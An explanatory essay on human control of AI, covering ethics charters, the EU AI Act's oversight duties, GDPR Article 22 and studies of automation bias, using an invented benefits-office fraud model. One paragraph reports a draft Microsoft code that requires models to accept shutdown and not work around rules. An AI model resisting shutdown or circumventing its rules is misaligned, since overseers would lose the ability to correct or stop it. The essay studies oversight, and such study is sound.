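# Human control of AI in ethics charters: explainable algorithms, limits on purpose, and checking whether AI is used

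## What do ethics charters promise about human control of AI, and what force do they have?

An AI ethics charter, sometimes called guidelines or a code of conduct, is a published statement of principles that an institution, company or group commits to follow when it builds or uses artificial intelligence. Ienca and Vayena (2020) mapped such documents for a committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, and found that their writers included private companies, research institutions and public bodies. They classed the documents as soft law, meaning rules that are presented as guides to conduct and that no court enforces in their own right. They also found that almost everyone agreed AI should be ethical, but people still disagreed about what that meant and which requirements and technical standards would achieve it.

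Many ethics charters promise human control of AI, meaning that people should be able to decide whether to use a system, change or reverse what it does, and stop it. They tend to pair this promise with more concrete commitments to use algorithms that someone can explain, confine each system to a stated purpose, submit systems to audits, and let people find out whether the organisation is using AI on them. Even with these commitments, people may not be in control, because an official with the power to overrule a system may never have time to do so.

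A charter differs from a technical standard and from a law mainly in who can hold the organisation to it. Standards bodies write detailed specifications, so an engineer can test a product against a standard and a buyer can write it into a contract. A law binds an organisation whether or not it agreed, and an authority can punish a breach. Often, only the organisation that made a charter's promises checks whether they were kept. A charter can gain force indirectly, for instance through employment law when an employer disciplines staff for ignoring it, or through consumer law when an authority treats a company's public promise as deceptive. That force extends only as far as those laws do.

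### An invented benefits office

An invented example makes the promises easier to compare. A benefits office receives 10,000 housing claims a month and pays 200 of them wrongly. It buys a model from a software company to pick out claims for a fraud check. The model flags 500 claims, including 150 of the 200 that are wrongly paid.

The model therefore puts 350 people with valid claims under suspicion and misses 50 bad claims. It still does much better than chance, because 500 claims drawn at random would contain about ten bad ones. But seven in ten of its flags are wrong, so a caseworker who accepts them without checking will usually be mistaken.

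The office might publish a charter promising that humans stay in control. A tenant who is one of the 350 flagged by mistake, and whose payment stops while the office investigates, might then learn from an explanation what in her claim triggered the flag. A limit on purpose would stop the office from passing her fraud score to the immigration authorities, for example. Auditors might find that the 350 mistakes fall mostly on one group of tenants. All of these protections depend on her or someone else knowing that the office used a model. If nobody tells her, she has no reason to ask for an explanation and will probably blame the delay on ordinary bureaucracy.

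### Counting the promises

*Principled Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2020 by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, is the best-known count of such promises. It compares 36 documents from governments, companies, advocacy groups and international bodies. The team chose documents for their prominence rather than at random, so the percentages describe only those 36 texts. They sorted the contents under 47 principles in eight themes and tallied how many documents contained each principle, so a passing mention counted as much as a detailed duty.

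Of the 36 documents, 25 (69%) included some form of human control. Most often this was a broad principle that people should control the technology, which appeared in 23 documents (64%). Only 12 (33%) provided for a person to review an automated decision, and three (8%) gave people a way to opt out of automated decisions. The broad principle would do little for the tenant in the example. She needs a person to review the decision, which two-thirds of the documents did not provide for.

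The neighbouring themes appeared more often. Transparency and explainability, which covers explainable algorithms, appeared in some form in 94% of the documents, and accountability, which covers audits, appeared in 97%. Under transparency, Fjeld and colleagues also distinguished two kinds of notification. One tells people that they are dealing with an AI system, which would cover a chatbot on the benefits office's website. The other tells people that an AI system made a decision about them, which is closer to what the flagged tenant lacks. An organisation can give the first kind of notice without the second, and a reader who saw only "transparency" in its charter would not know. None of the 47 principles was specifically about confining a system to a stated purpose. The closest were privacy principles about people's control over the use of their data.

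Later studies have counted more documents, but they don't simply update the Harvard figures. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) coded 112 documents from 25 countries for 25 ethical topics. It found meaningful differences between the public, private and non-governmental sectors, where other researchers had stressed consensus. Its documents date from 2016 to mid-2019, much the same years as Harvard's. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, 2023) covered 200 documents and put transparency, explainability and auditability into a single category, which was the most common. The combined count doesn't separate support for explanation from support for auditing, yet an office can explain its model to claimants without letting auditors examine it, or do the reverse.

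### What four texts contain

Counts of charters do not show how much their wording varies. In December 2018 the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice adopted a charter for courts, which Digital Watch's *European Ethical Charter on the use of AI in judicial systems* describes as the first of its kind. The commission addressed it to the public and private bodies that design or deploy AI tools for processing judicial decisions and data, and to the legislators who regulate them. The last of the charter's five principles is titled "under user control", and "user" covers both judges and parties to a case. A judge should be able to go back to the decisions and data behind a result, and need not follow that result. A party should be told in plain language whether AI has processed the case, and should be able to object and have a court hear the case directly.

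The last of the twelve Universal Guidelines for AI, which a coalition of civil society groups called The Public Voice issued in October 2018, obliges an institution to terminate its AI system if human control of the system is no longer possible. No other text in this comparison goes as far. But the guideline sets no test for when control has been lost. If the caseworkers at the benefits office fall so far behind that they approve every flag unread, control has lapsed, but it is still possible because the office could hire more people. Read literally, the guideline would not require the office to terminate the system. Another guideline is of more everyday use to the tenant because it gives everyone the right to a final determination by a person.

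The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, adopted its own charter on 26 January 2026. It had begun to introduce AI tools, some of them to assist judges in their judicial work. The CJEU's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Charter* (2026) uses its strongest wording for that judicial work: judges and advocates general "remain in full control", and AI systems may not take on decisions. For the rest of the institution's business, it promises "appropriate human oversight". It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. The Court fears that such over-reliance could freeze the development of case law and favour certain legal cultures over others. To counter this, users are to check each output for accuracy and completeness and report even simple doubts, and an individual is to be answerable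 for every finished document.

The four means are spread unevenly over these three texts.

| Text | Explanation | Stated purpose | Audit | Finding out about AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe charter, 2018 | Yes: processing methods must be accessible and understandable | In part: processing must serve clear purposes | Yes, by outsiders | Yes: parties learn of AI processing and may object |
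| Universal Guidelines, 2018 | Yes: people may learn the factors and logic behind a decision | In part: institutions must evaluate a system's purpose before deployment | In part: an evaluation before deployment | In part: the public must know which institution is responsible |
| CJEU charter, 2026 | In part: for the Court's members and staff | Yes: "only for the intended purpose" of each system | In part: for systems the Court or its contractors develop | In part: for users, and for people who receive unverified output |

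Of the three charters, the Court's sets the firmest limits on what AI may be used for. The Court commits to identifying and documenting the purpose of each system and using it for nothing else. It promises regular tests and audits only for systems developed by its own services or contractors. For a product bought from a software company, it promises only to take reasonable steps, based on the information available, to select one that respects fundamental rights. The charter does not provide for outside auditors, although the Council of Europe's commission had recommended them to courts more than seven years earlier.

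The two court charters differ even more on disclosure. The CJEU promises that users will know when they are interacting with an AI system. It also promises to label AI-generated content that reaches someone other than the person who requested it, but only if nobody has verified the content. An AI-written summary therefore needs no label once a member of staff has checked it. The charter does not oblige the Court to tell the parties to a case that it used AI in handling it. Arguably, the parties do not need to know if a judge has checked everything and answers for the result, because the tool then matters no more than the choice of word processor. But that reasoning depends on the checking having worked, and the parties have the strongest motive to find out whether it did.

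Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, from September 2026, covers how the company's models should behave, whereas the other three texts cover what people and institutions do with a system. *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) quotes the company's guiding idea, "people matter more than AI", and reports that Microsoft tied the timing partly to recent hacking campaigns carried out with AI agents, which are systems that perform tasks through a series of their own actions. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

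Those provisions restrain the model, and none of them is one of the four means. They address a worry that hardly arises with the fraud model, which cannot resist being switched off. In turn, a model that accepts shutdown protects people only if somebody has grounds to shut it down, and those grounds usually come from explanations and audits. The text is so far a proposal. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reported that the 37-page draft is to guide model development in 2027 and beyond. Microsoft had not yet used it in training, and opened it to public consultation in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026).

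### The law behind the charters

In the European Union, the AI Act now gives legal force to some of these promises. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. The Act bans a short list of practices. It sets the heaviest duties for high-risk systems and lighter disclosure duties for things like chatbots and synthetic images. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots.

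High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is uses listed in an annex, including hiring, education, credit, law enforcement, public benefits and the work of judges. The second is mostly AI that serves as a safety component in a product already under EU safety law, such as a medical device, when an outside body must assess that product.

The Act divides the duties mainly between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. In the invented example, the software company is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer. If the office had built the model itself, it would be both. The split matters for the four means because the provider knows how the model works and decides what records it can keep, while the deployer knows the claimants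 and makes the decisions about them. An office that promises explanations in its charter can therefore give only those that its supplier has made possible.

The fraud model would almost certainly count as high-risk, because the annex covers systems that public authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits, and whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act exempts systems that only perform preparatory tasks, but not if they profile individuals. A fraud score does profile individuals, so the software company could not rely on the exemption by arguing that its model only prepares work for a human caseworker.

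The high-risk duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to the amendment itself, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Parliament took its position on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June, though some accounts place the adoption in May. The act is dated 8 July and was published in the Official Journal on 24 July. In the preamble, the legislators blame the delay on late technical standards and on member states that had not yet set up their supervisory arrangements. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, gives the delay as 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for products.

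The disclosure duties still begin on 2 August 2026. The duties for listed high-risk uses now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned organisations against reading this as a general pause. The legislators also used the same act to prohibit AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

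For the tenant, though, the postponed duties matter most. As of December 2026, the company that provides the office's chatbot must design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI system. The AI Act does not yet require the office to tell the tenant that a model flagged her claim, or to have trained staff oversee that model, because both duties apply to high-risk systems and do not take effect for another year. In the meantime, data protection law gives her some rights, chiefly against decisions made without human involvement. For any other protection, she depends on what the office has promised in its charter.

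The amendment also softened a duty that directly affects human control. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, as the European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble. The legislators thought the old duty was too heavy, particularly for smaller firms. An office that offers its caseworkers a short course might satisfy the new wording even if few of them finish it knowing that seven flags in ten are wrong.

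Once the high-risk duties apply, a breach can cost a company up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm. No charter has that kind of force. The software company would face the full penalty for a model without proper records, but the benefits office that ignored those records might face no fine in some countries, because the Act lets each member state decide how far authorities can fine public bodies.

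In its charter, the CJEU undertook to comply with all of the AI Act "as far as practically possible", without waiting for the official dates. Six months later, the legislators postponed those dates, so the Court's promise now applies almost two years before the law does to listed uses, which include AI that helps judges research and apply the law. The promise is less enforceable than the law will be elsewhere. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the Act against EU institutions, but the legislators exempted the Court from that supervision when it acts in its judicial capacity. A litigant who suspected that a judge had relied too heavily on AI would have to complain to the Court itself.

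## What does it take for a person to be in control of an AI system?

The CJEU's judges are to remain in full control, and other institutions describe their AI as "ultimately human-controlled". Either phrase could refer to at least four powers: deciding whether to delegate a task to the system, intervening while it runs to change what it is about to do, reversing a result afterwards, and shutting the system down. Different people often hold these powers, and an organisation may keep one and lose the rest. For example, a bank may be able to unblock a customer's card after a mistake but unable to intervene before the card is declined.

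The word "ultimately" promises very little, because an institution could use it while keeping only the power to shut the system down. An official who wanted to spare one claimant would then have to switch the system off for all of them.

People choose how much to delegate to an AI system before it acts. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, propose basing that choice on risk. They would let AI act alone on routine work such as data entry, have people supervise its proposals where the risk is moderate, and leave the final decision to a person where the stakes are highest, as in surgery. More human control isn't always safer, though. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, point out that a self-driving car, unlike a human driver, cannot be drunk.

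Engineers and lawyers often describe control with three labels. A person is *in the loop* if the system's output has no effect until she acts on it. A person *on the loop* watches a system that acts by itself, and can intervene or stop it if something looks wrong. Writers use *over the loop* more loosely, but it usually means a person sets the goals and limits, decides whether to use the system at all, and reviews how it has performed. A person in any of these roles may still be unable to reverse a result. For example, a caseworker in the loop who approves a benefit cut may have no way to restore the payment when she learns she was wrong.

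The labels also describe only where a person stands, and someone can stand in the right place without controlling anything. This worry lies behind the phrase "meaningful human control". According to Abbink and colleagues, a British campaign group called Article 36 began circulating the phrase in 2013, in the debate over weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Its supporters argued that a soldier who presses the fire button whenever a computer prompts him, without understanding what is happening, is not in control in any sense that matters. Many governments liked the phrase, partly because it spared them from defining autonomy, but "meaningful" still needed a definition.

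### Tracking and tracing

The most influential explanation is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It builds on work on free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see strong reasons to run into the street and help an injured neighbour, and still be unable to go. Her behaviour comes from her own mind, but it doesn't respond to her reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from a single mind to an arrangement of people, machines and software, and propose two conditions for human control.

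They call one condition *tracking*. A system meets it if its behaviour responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. This depends on how the system would have behaved if the circumstances had been different. Their example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It sorted new pictures correctly, but by detecting snow, which happened to appear behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A good record on past cases therefore doesn't establish tracking, because the system may have been relying on something that merely coincided with the right answer.

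The other condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. She doesn't have to be present when the system acts. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car at the moment of the crash, yet we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink. Similarly, a pilot trapped by a faulty collision-avoidance system may be blameless if he had no chance to check it, and responsibility then falls on the people who built or inspected it.

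Tracing requires the same person to both understand what a system can do and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody meets the condition, even though everyone means well and the group has all the necessary knowledge.

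### Four conditions on the overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and give four conditions that would need to hold for a person to do that reliably.

- **Causal power:** she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only what they call a pseudo-option, and so does an office that ignores her objections by default.
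- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. She doesn't need complete knowledge.
- **Self-control:** she can choose an action and carry it through. Someone who is exhausted lacks this, and so does someone whose job is so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, and gives proper weight to the other interests involved.

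On their view, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. All of this comes in degrees, and "effective" means effective enough for the setting.

The self-control condition means that designing the safeguard includes designing the person's job. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. An employer could write "human oversight" into a charter without changing these working conditions.

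### Where the two accounts come apart

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who has an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. She knows this, and uses it in an unlawful attack because it will give her an advantage. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, and its behaviour traces back to someone who understood it well.

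The commander fails the standard set by Sterz and colleagues. She has the power, the knowledge and the self-control, but her intentions don't fit the role. They don't discuss her case, but they say their conditions can apply to many roles besides the official overseer's. They reach the same verdict on a racist who supervises a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

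The accounts are compatible because they answer different questions. The commander plainly controls her weapon, which is why we blame her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say explicitly that a system can be under meaningful control and still pursue bad goals. But charters offer human control to the public as a safeguard, and nobody would call the commander a safeguard. The four conditions are therefore the better test of whether human control works as a safeguard.

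The accounts can also diverge in the other direction, when a system passes tracking and tracing but has no effective overseer. An example would be a future weapon that reliably follows its commanders' lawful reasons and is launched by officers who understand it and accept responsibility for it, but that nobody can call back. It could pass tracking and tracing because *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* bases control mainly on the fit between a system's behaviour and people's reasons, and only secondarily on a causal link. It would have no effective overseer because nobody has causal power over it after launch. Anyone who thinks people should be able to change their minds will find that a serious loss.

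Both accounts face objections. Tracking depends on the relevant reasons, but the definition doesn't specify whose reasons those are. A claimant, a finance director and a legislator may want different things from a fraud check. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that even when everyone agrees which reasons matter, those reasons often don't favour one option, so a system can't follow the balance of reasons. For example, when someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist, neither may be better, even though the two are hardly equal.

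Kozlovski examines three proposals for deciding what a system should track and finds that none settles the question. The first would have the system follow only good reasons, but then a self-driving car might refuse to take a gambler to the casino. The second would set explicit moral boundaries on the system's operation, but choices within those boundaries would remain unsettled. The third would rank reasons from immediate wishes to more distant aims such as safety, so that a car could take back control from a driver who fails to brake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had already conceded that people who accept tracking may disagree about whether a given system achieves it. The difficulty looks manageable in an office, where designers can route unsettled cases to a person who must then take responsibility for the choice, but in traffic there is no time to do this.

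A different complaint about the four conditions is that words like "sufficient" and "fitting" are vague. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge this but say it is deliberate, because a factory robot may need a stop button, while for an admissions tool it may be enough that staff can disregard the output. The reply is fair, but an organisation can use the conditions only to decide what to look for, not how much of it is enough.

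A more worrying objection is that hardly anyone could meet all four conditions alone. Organisations often buy AI because it is faster or more accurate than their staff, and then appoint the same staff to supervise it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) respond by dividing the work. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects individual reports as they appear, a developer watches for declining performance over many patients, and a compliance officer can order the retraining of the model. This division helps only if the radiologist's corrections reach the developer. It also makes it easier to blame someone who had no means of preventing the harm, a danger that Gaube and colleagues describe as an illusion of human control.

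Researchers have not settled on either account. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of the health literature, found tracing in 17 of the records it covered and tracking in 12, but no consistent view of which conditions are essential.

### What Article 14 asks of the provider

In Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's legislators listed requirements for human control rather than adopting a theory of it, and they addressed most of the requirements to the provider. The table follows the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which incorporates the July 2026 amendment. The right-hand column shows what the deployer still has to do.

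| Clause | What the provider must do | What it leaves to the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use | Doing the overseeing |
| 14(2) | Aim oversight at risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse | Noticing the risks that arise in its own work |
| 14(3) | Match the measures to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context; build them in or specify them for the deployer | Carrying out the measures that the provider specified |
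| 14(4)(a) | Enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to watch for faults | Training, and time to watch |
| 14(4)(b) | Enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias | Doing something about the bias |
| 14(4)(c) | Enable overseers to interpret the output correctly | Deciding what should follow from an output |
| 14(4)(d) | Enable overseers to set aside or reverse an output, or not use the system in a given case | Giving staff the authority to do so |
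| 14(4)(e) | Enable overseers to intervene, or to bring the system to a safe halt | Deciding who may stop it, and when |
| 14(5) | For remote biometric identification, provide for two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it | Supplying the two people |

EU or national law can waive the two-person rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum where legislators consider it disproportionate. A false match in these settings can do a lot of damage.

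Article 14(4) covers three of the four powers fairly well. Clause (d) covers reversing results, and clause (e) covers intervening and shutting the system down. The article covers the power to delegate only case by case, by letting the overseer decide not to use the system in a given situation. The deployer's management still decides whether to use the system at all, and Article 14 does not help an overseer who thinks the office should never have bought it.

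Article 14 requires the provider only to ensure that people are "enabled" to do what is on the list, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". It doesn't specify how many outputs a person must check or how much time they should have for each. Sterz and colleagues compared the list with their own conditions and found that it covers causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but says little about intentions. They also noticed that the list mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. A caseworker might read a fraud score correctly and not know that the model used an old address.

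The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and, if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months. Otherwise they remain free to organise their own resources, which could allow the 15-second check. A regulator could argue that a caseworker given so little time lacks "necessary support", but the Act contains no number to support that argument.

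### Decisions that nobody takes: Article 22 of the GDPR

These duties don't yet apply to the fraud model. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.

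Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on the word "solely". An organisation could try to escape the article by having an employee sign off whatever the computer produces, but data protection authorities have long said that a token signature doesn't count. The case is harder when one organisation runs the computer and another signs off its output.

The CJEU decided such a case on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also saw that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in the law, because the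 lender couldn't explain the score and the agency, which could, would not count as having made a decision.

The judgment shifts the focus from who signs a decision to what settles the outcome, which seems right. Oddly, though, the same score, calculated the same way, may or may not be a decision under Article 22, depending on how other people later use it. An agency therefore has to know how its customers use its scores to know its own legal position.

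Article 22 may change. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the European Commission's package of November 2025, which covered both the GDPR and the AI Act. The GDPR proposal would replace the right "not to be subject" to such decisions with a rule that organisations may make them only on one of the three existing grounds. It would also let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would matter most to customers of lenders and insurers, who could no longer argue that the company should have used a person instead.

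The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seem to have been unconvinced at first. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) an early Council text that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. That draft was not binding, and the governments agreed their formal position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that negotiations with Parliament come next. The present Article 22 applies until the two institutions agree.

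### Who controls the fraud model?

Suppose the invented benefits office has connected its fraud model directly to the payment system. The model scores the month's 10,000 claims overnight, flags 500, and stops payment on them before anyone arrives at work. Caseworkers then open the flagged files one by one and release the money where they find nothing wrong.

The director holds the power to delegate, because she bought the model and decided what a flag would trigger. She can also shut it down, and the caseworkers can reverse a stopped payment. But nobody has the power to intervene before a payment stops, which is what would help a tenant whose rent is due that morning. The caseworkers see a claim only after the payment has stopped, and the software company's engineers could raise the threshold for a flag but never see the claims.

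Whether the office passes the tracking test depends on which reasons count. The model catches three-quarters of the bad claims and leaves alone about 96% of the valid ones. That is fairly responsive if the aim is to find fraud without troubling most honest people, but poor if the aim is to ensure that nobody loses rent money without good grounds, because most of the stopped payments were for valid claims. The second reading is more convincing here because stopping the payment does the harm.

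Tracing could fail here just as it did with the weapon. Suppose the engineers know how often the flags are wrong but think a caseworker checks each one before payments stop. The director knows that payments stop at once and accepts that she answers for it, but she believes most flags are right. Neither the engineers nor the director meets both requirements for tracing. The caseworkers don't meet all four conditions. They may be alert and conscientious, but they have no causal power over the stop, and they also lack epistemic access unless someone tells them the error rate.

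Article 22 very probably applies already. No person decided to stop the tenant's payment, and losing it affects her significantly, so the office needs a law that authorises the practice and protects her interests. Adding a caseworker who approves each flag without reading it would not exempt the office from this requirement, given the Court's reasoning in SCHUFA.

The office could instead keep paying every flagged claim until a caseworker has examined it. That would put the caseworkers in the loop, with about 25 flags to examine each working day, and give them the power that nobody now has. The drawback is that 150 wrongly paid claims would continue to be paid for the days or weeks it takes someone to reach them.

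## Do human overseers catch the errors they are there to catch?

When caseworkers must examine each flag before a payment stops, tenants' protection depends on how well those caseworkers spot wrong flags. Research on people in similar jobs suggests that they catch some errors, miss many, and introduce a few of their own.

### What the policies ask of people

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 documents that require or recommend such oversight. They include laws and bills from several continents, official guidance, and texts about two disputed kinds of American risk score, one for criminal courts and one for child welfare. Green looked only at oversight of individual decisions, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a score.

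Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Green objects that officials already make the final decision in many of the cases that cause public anger, so the restriction doesn't apply to them. He adds that it may tempt other agencies to add a token human signature. The SCHUFA judgment has since made that riskier in the EU, but it doesn't cover cases where an official weighs the score and actually decides.

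Fourteen documents rely on officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm. Green replies that people tend to depart from it in the wrong cases. He cites a study in which London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges err in the other direction by frequently overriding recommendations to release defendants, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

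The remaining seven ask for "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it precisely. Green finds three elements in them: the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands it, and weighs all the relevant information instead of relying on the algorithm. Judges can already disagree with the algorithm, and the results just described came from that arrangement. Getting reviewers to weigh all the relevant information is very hard, because automation bias persists even after they are trained and explicitly told to verify the output.

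Green also thinks that some of these policies contradict themselves. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score provided that it didn't determine the sentence, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score that changes no sentences is useless, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some of them.

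He concludes that agencies should have to publish a justification before using an algorithm, not that they should let algorithms run alone. The justification would include evidence that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. Developers would test the algorithm on laypeople in a laboratory, then on practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring it after adoption. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, votes on surveillance technology. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, whatever the tests showed.

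The benefits office could run such a test cheaply by giving its caseworkers a few hundred old flags whose outcomes it already knows and counting how many they judge correctly.

One difficulty is that this holds algorithms to a standard that unaided officials have never had to meet. Green himself cites research in which algorithms predicted more accurately and fairly than public servants, and research in which an algorithm's advice improved people's predictions even though they were bad at judging when to ignore it. In doubtful cases he would leave the decision to people until there is evidence, which is cautious only if people were already deciding reasonably well.

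Others had raised the same doubts. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, argued that EU policy papers on AI ethics ignored earlier research on the limits of human control. Walter (2023) recommended using human overseers only where someone has shown that they prevent harm in the case at hand. Legislators have mostly not followed this advice. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require anyone to show that the overseers catch errors. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard for policymakers in the United States.

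### Experiments with algorithmic advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on whether overseers correct a discriminatory system. The experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes as a proxy for job performance, and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money as a proxy for creditworthiness.

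The researchers trained two kinds of model on the results. A "generic" model included gender and nationality in its inputs and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" model left both out. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with grades from one of the models. They earned more if they picked applicants who performed well. The researchers told those given the generic model's grades that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

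The warning made no difference. Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the model graded one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the model.

Yet this weak influence still changed whom participants picked. Those without a model favoured women over men, those with the fair model showed no gender preference, and those with the generic model favoured men. The fair model did not remove the bias about nationality. Leaving gender out of the model did more for equal treatment than warning its users, which suggests that fixing the system is more likely to work than asking people to compensate for it.

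Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as algorithm aversion, meaning reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the experiment for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The setting was artificial, since participants chose strangers for a sums test and earned only a few euros. But they were professionals in the relevant fields, and in follow-up interviews some said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. That pressure is presumably stronger in a real job.

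Gaube and colleagues distinguish three things that oversight might achieve. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. Synergy, the most demanding, requires the person to rely on the system when it is right and intervene when it is wrong, so that person and system together outperform either alone. The professionals in the Commission's experiment fell well short of synergy, because those with a model earned no more than those without one.

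Green also cites Kiani and colleagues (2020), who found that an AI assistant's errors made pathologists' judgments worse. Oversight helped in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff see a score predicting whether a child will be removed from home within two years. Green reports that De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that the staff could override many of the algorithm's errors. Perhaps it helped that they could also see the details of the call. If so, a caseworker who can open the tenant's file should do better than one who sees only a score.

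### Why overseers miss errors, and what might help

Automation bias can lead an overseer to do nothing because the system raised no alarm, or to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The best-supported remedy in Green's review is to have people reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, which improved joint decisions in several experiments, including one of his own. This is awkward to apply in the benefits office, where a caseworker receives a file because the model flagged it. The office could mix in some unflagged claims and reveal the score only after she has recorded her view, but she would then spend time reviewing those extra claims, nearly all of which are valid.

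It is also hard to prove that automation bias affected a particular decision. You would need to know what an unbiased overseer would have decided, and in matters of fairness people may not agree on the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable proof. A tenant who suspects that her caseworker simply deferred to the model would therefore need an expert to testify, which would be expensive.

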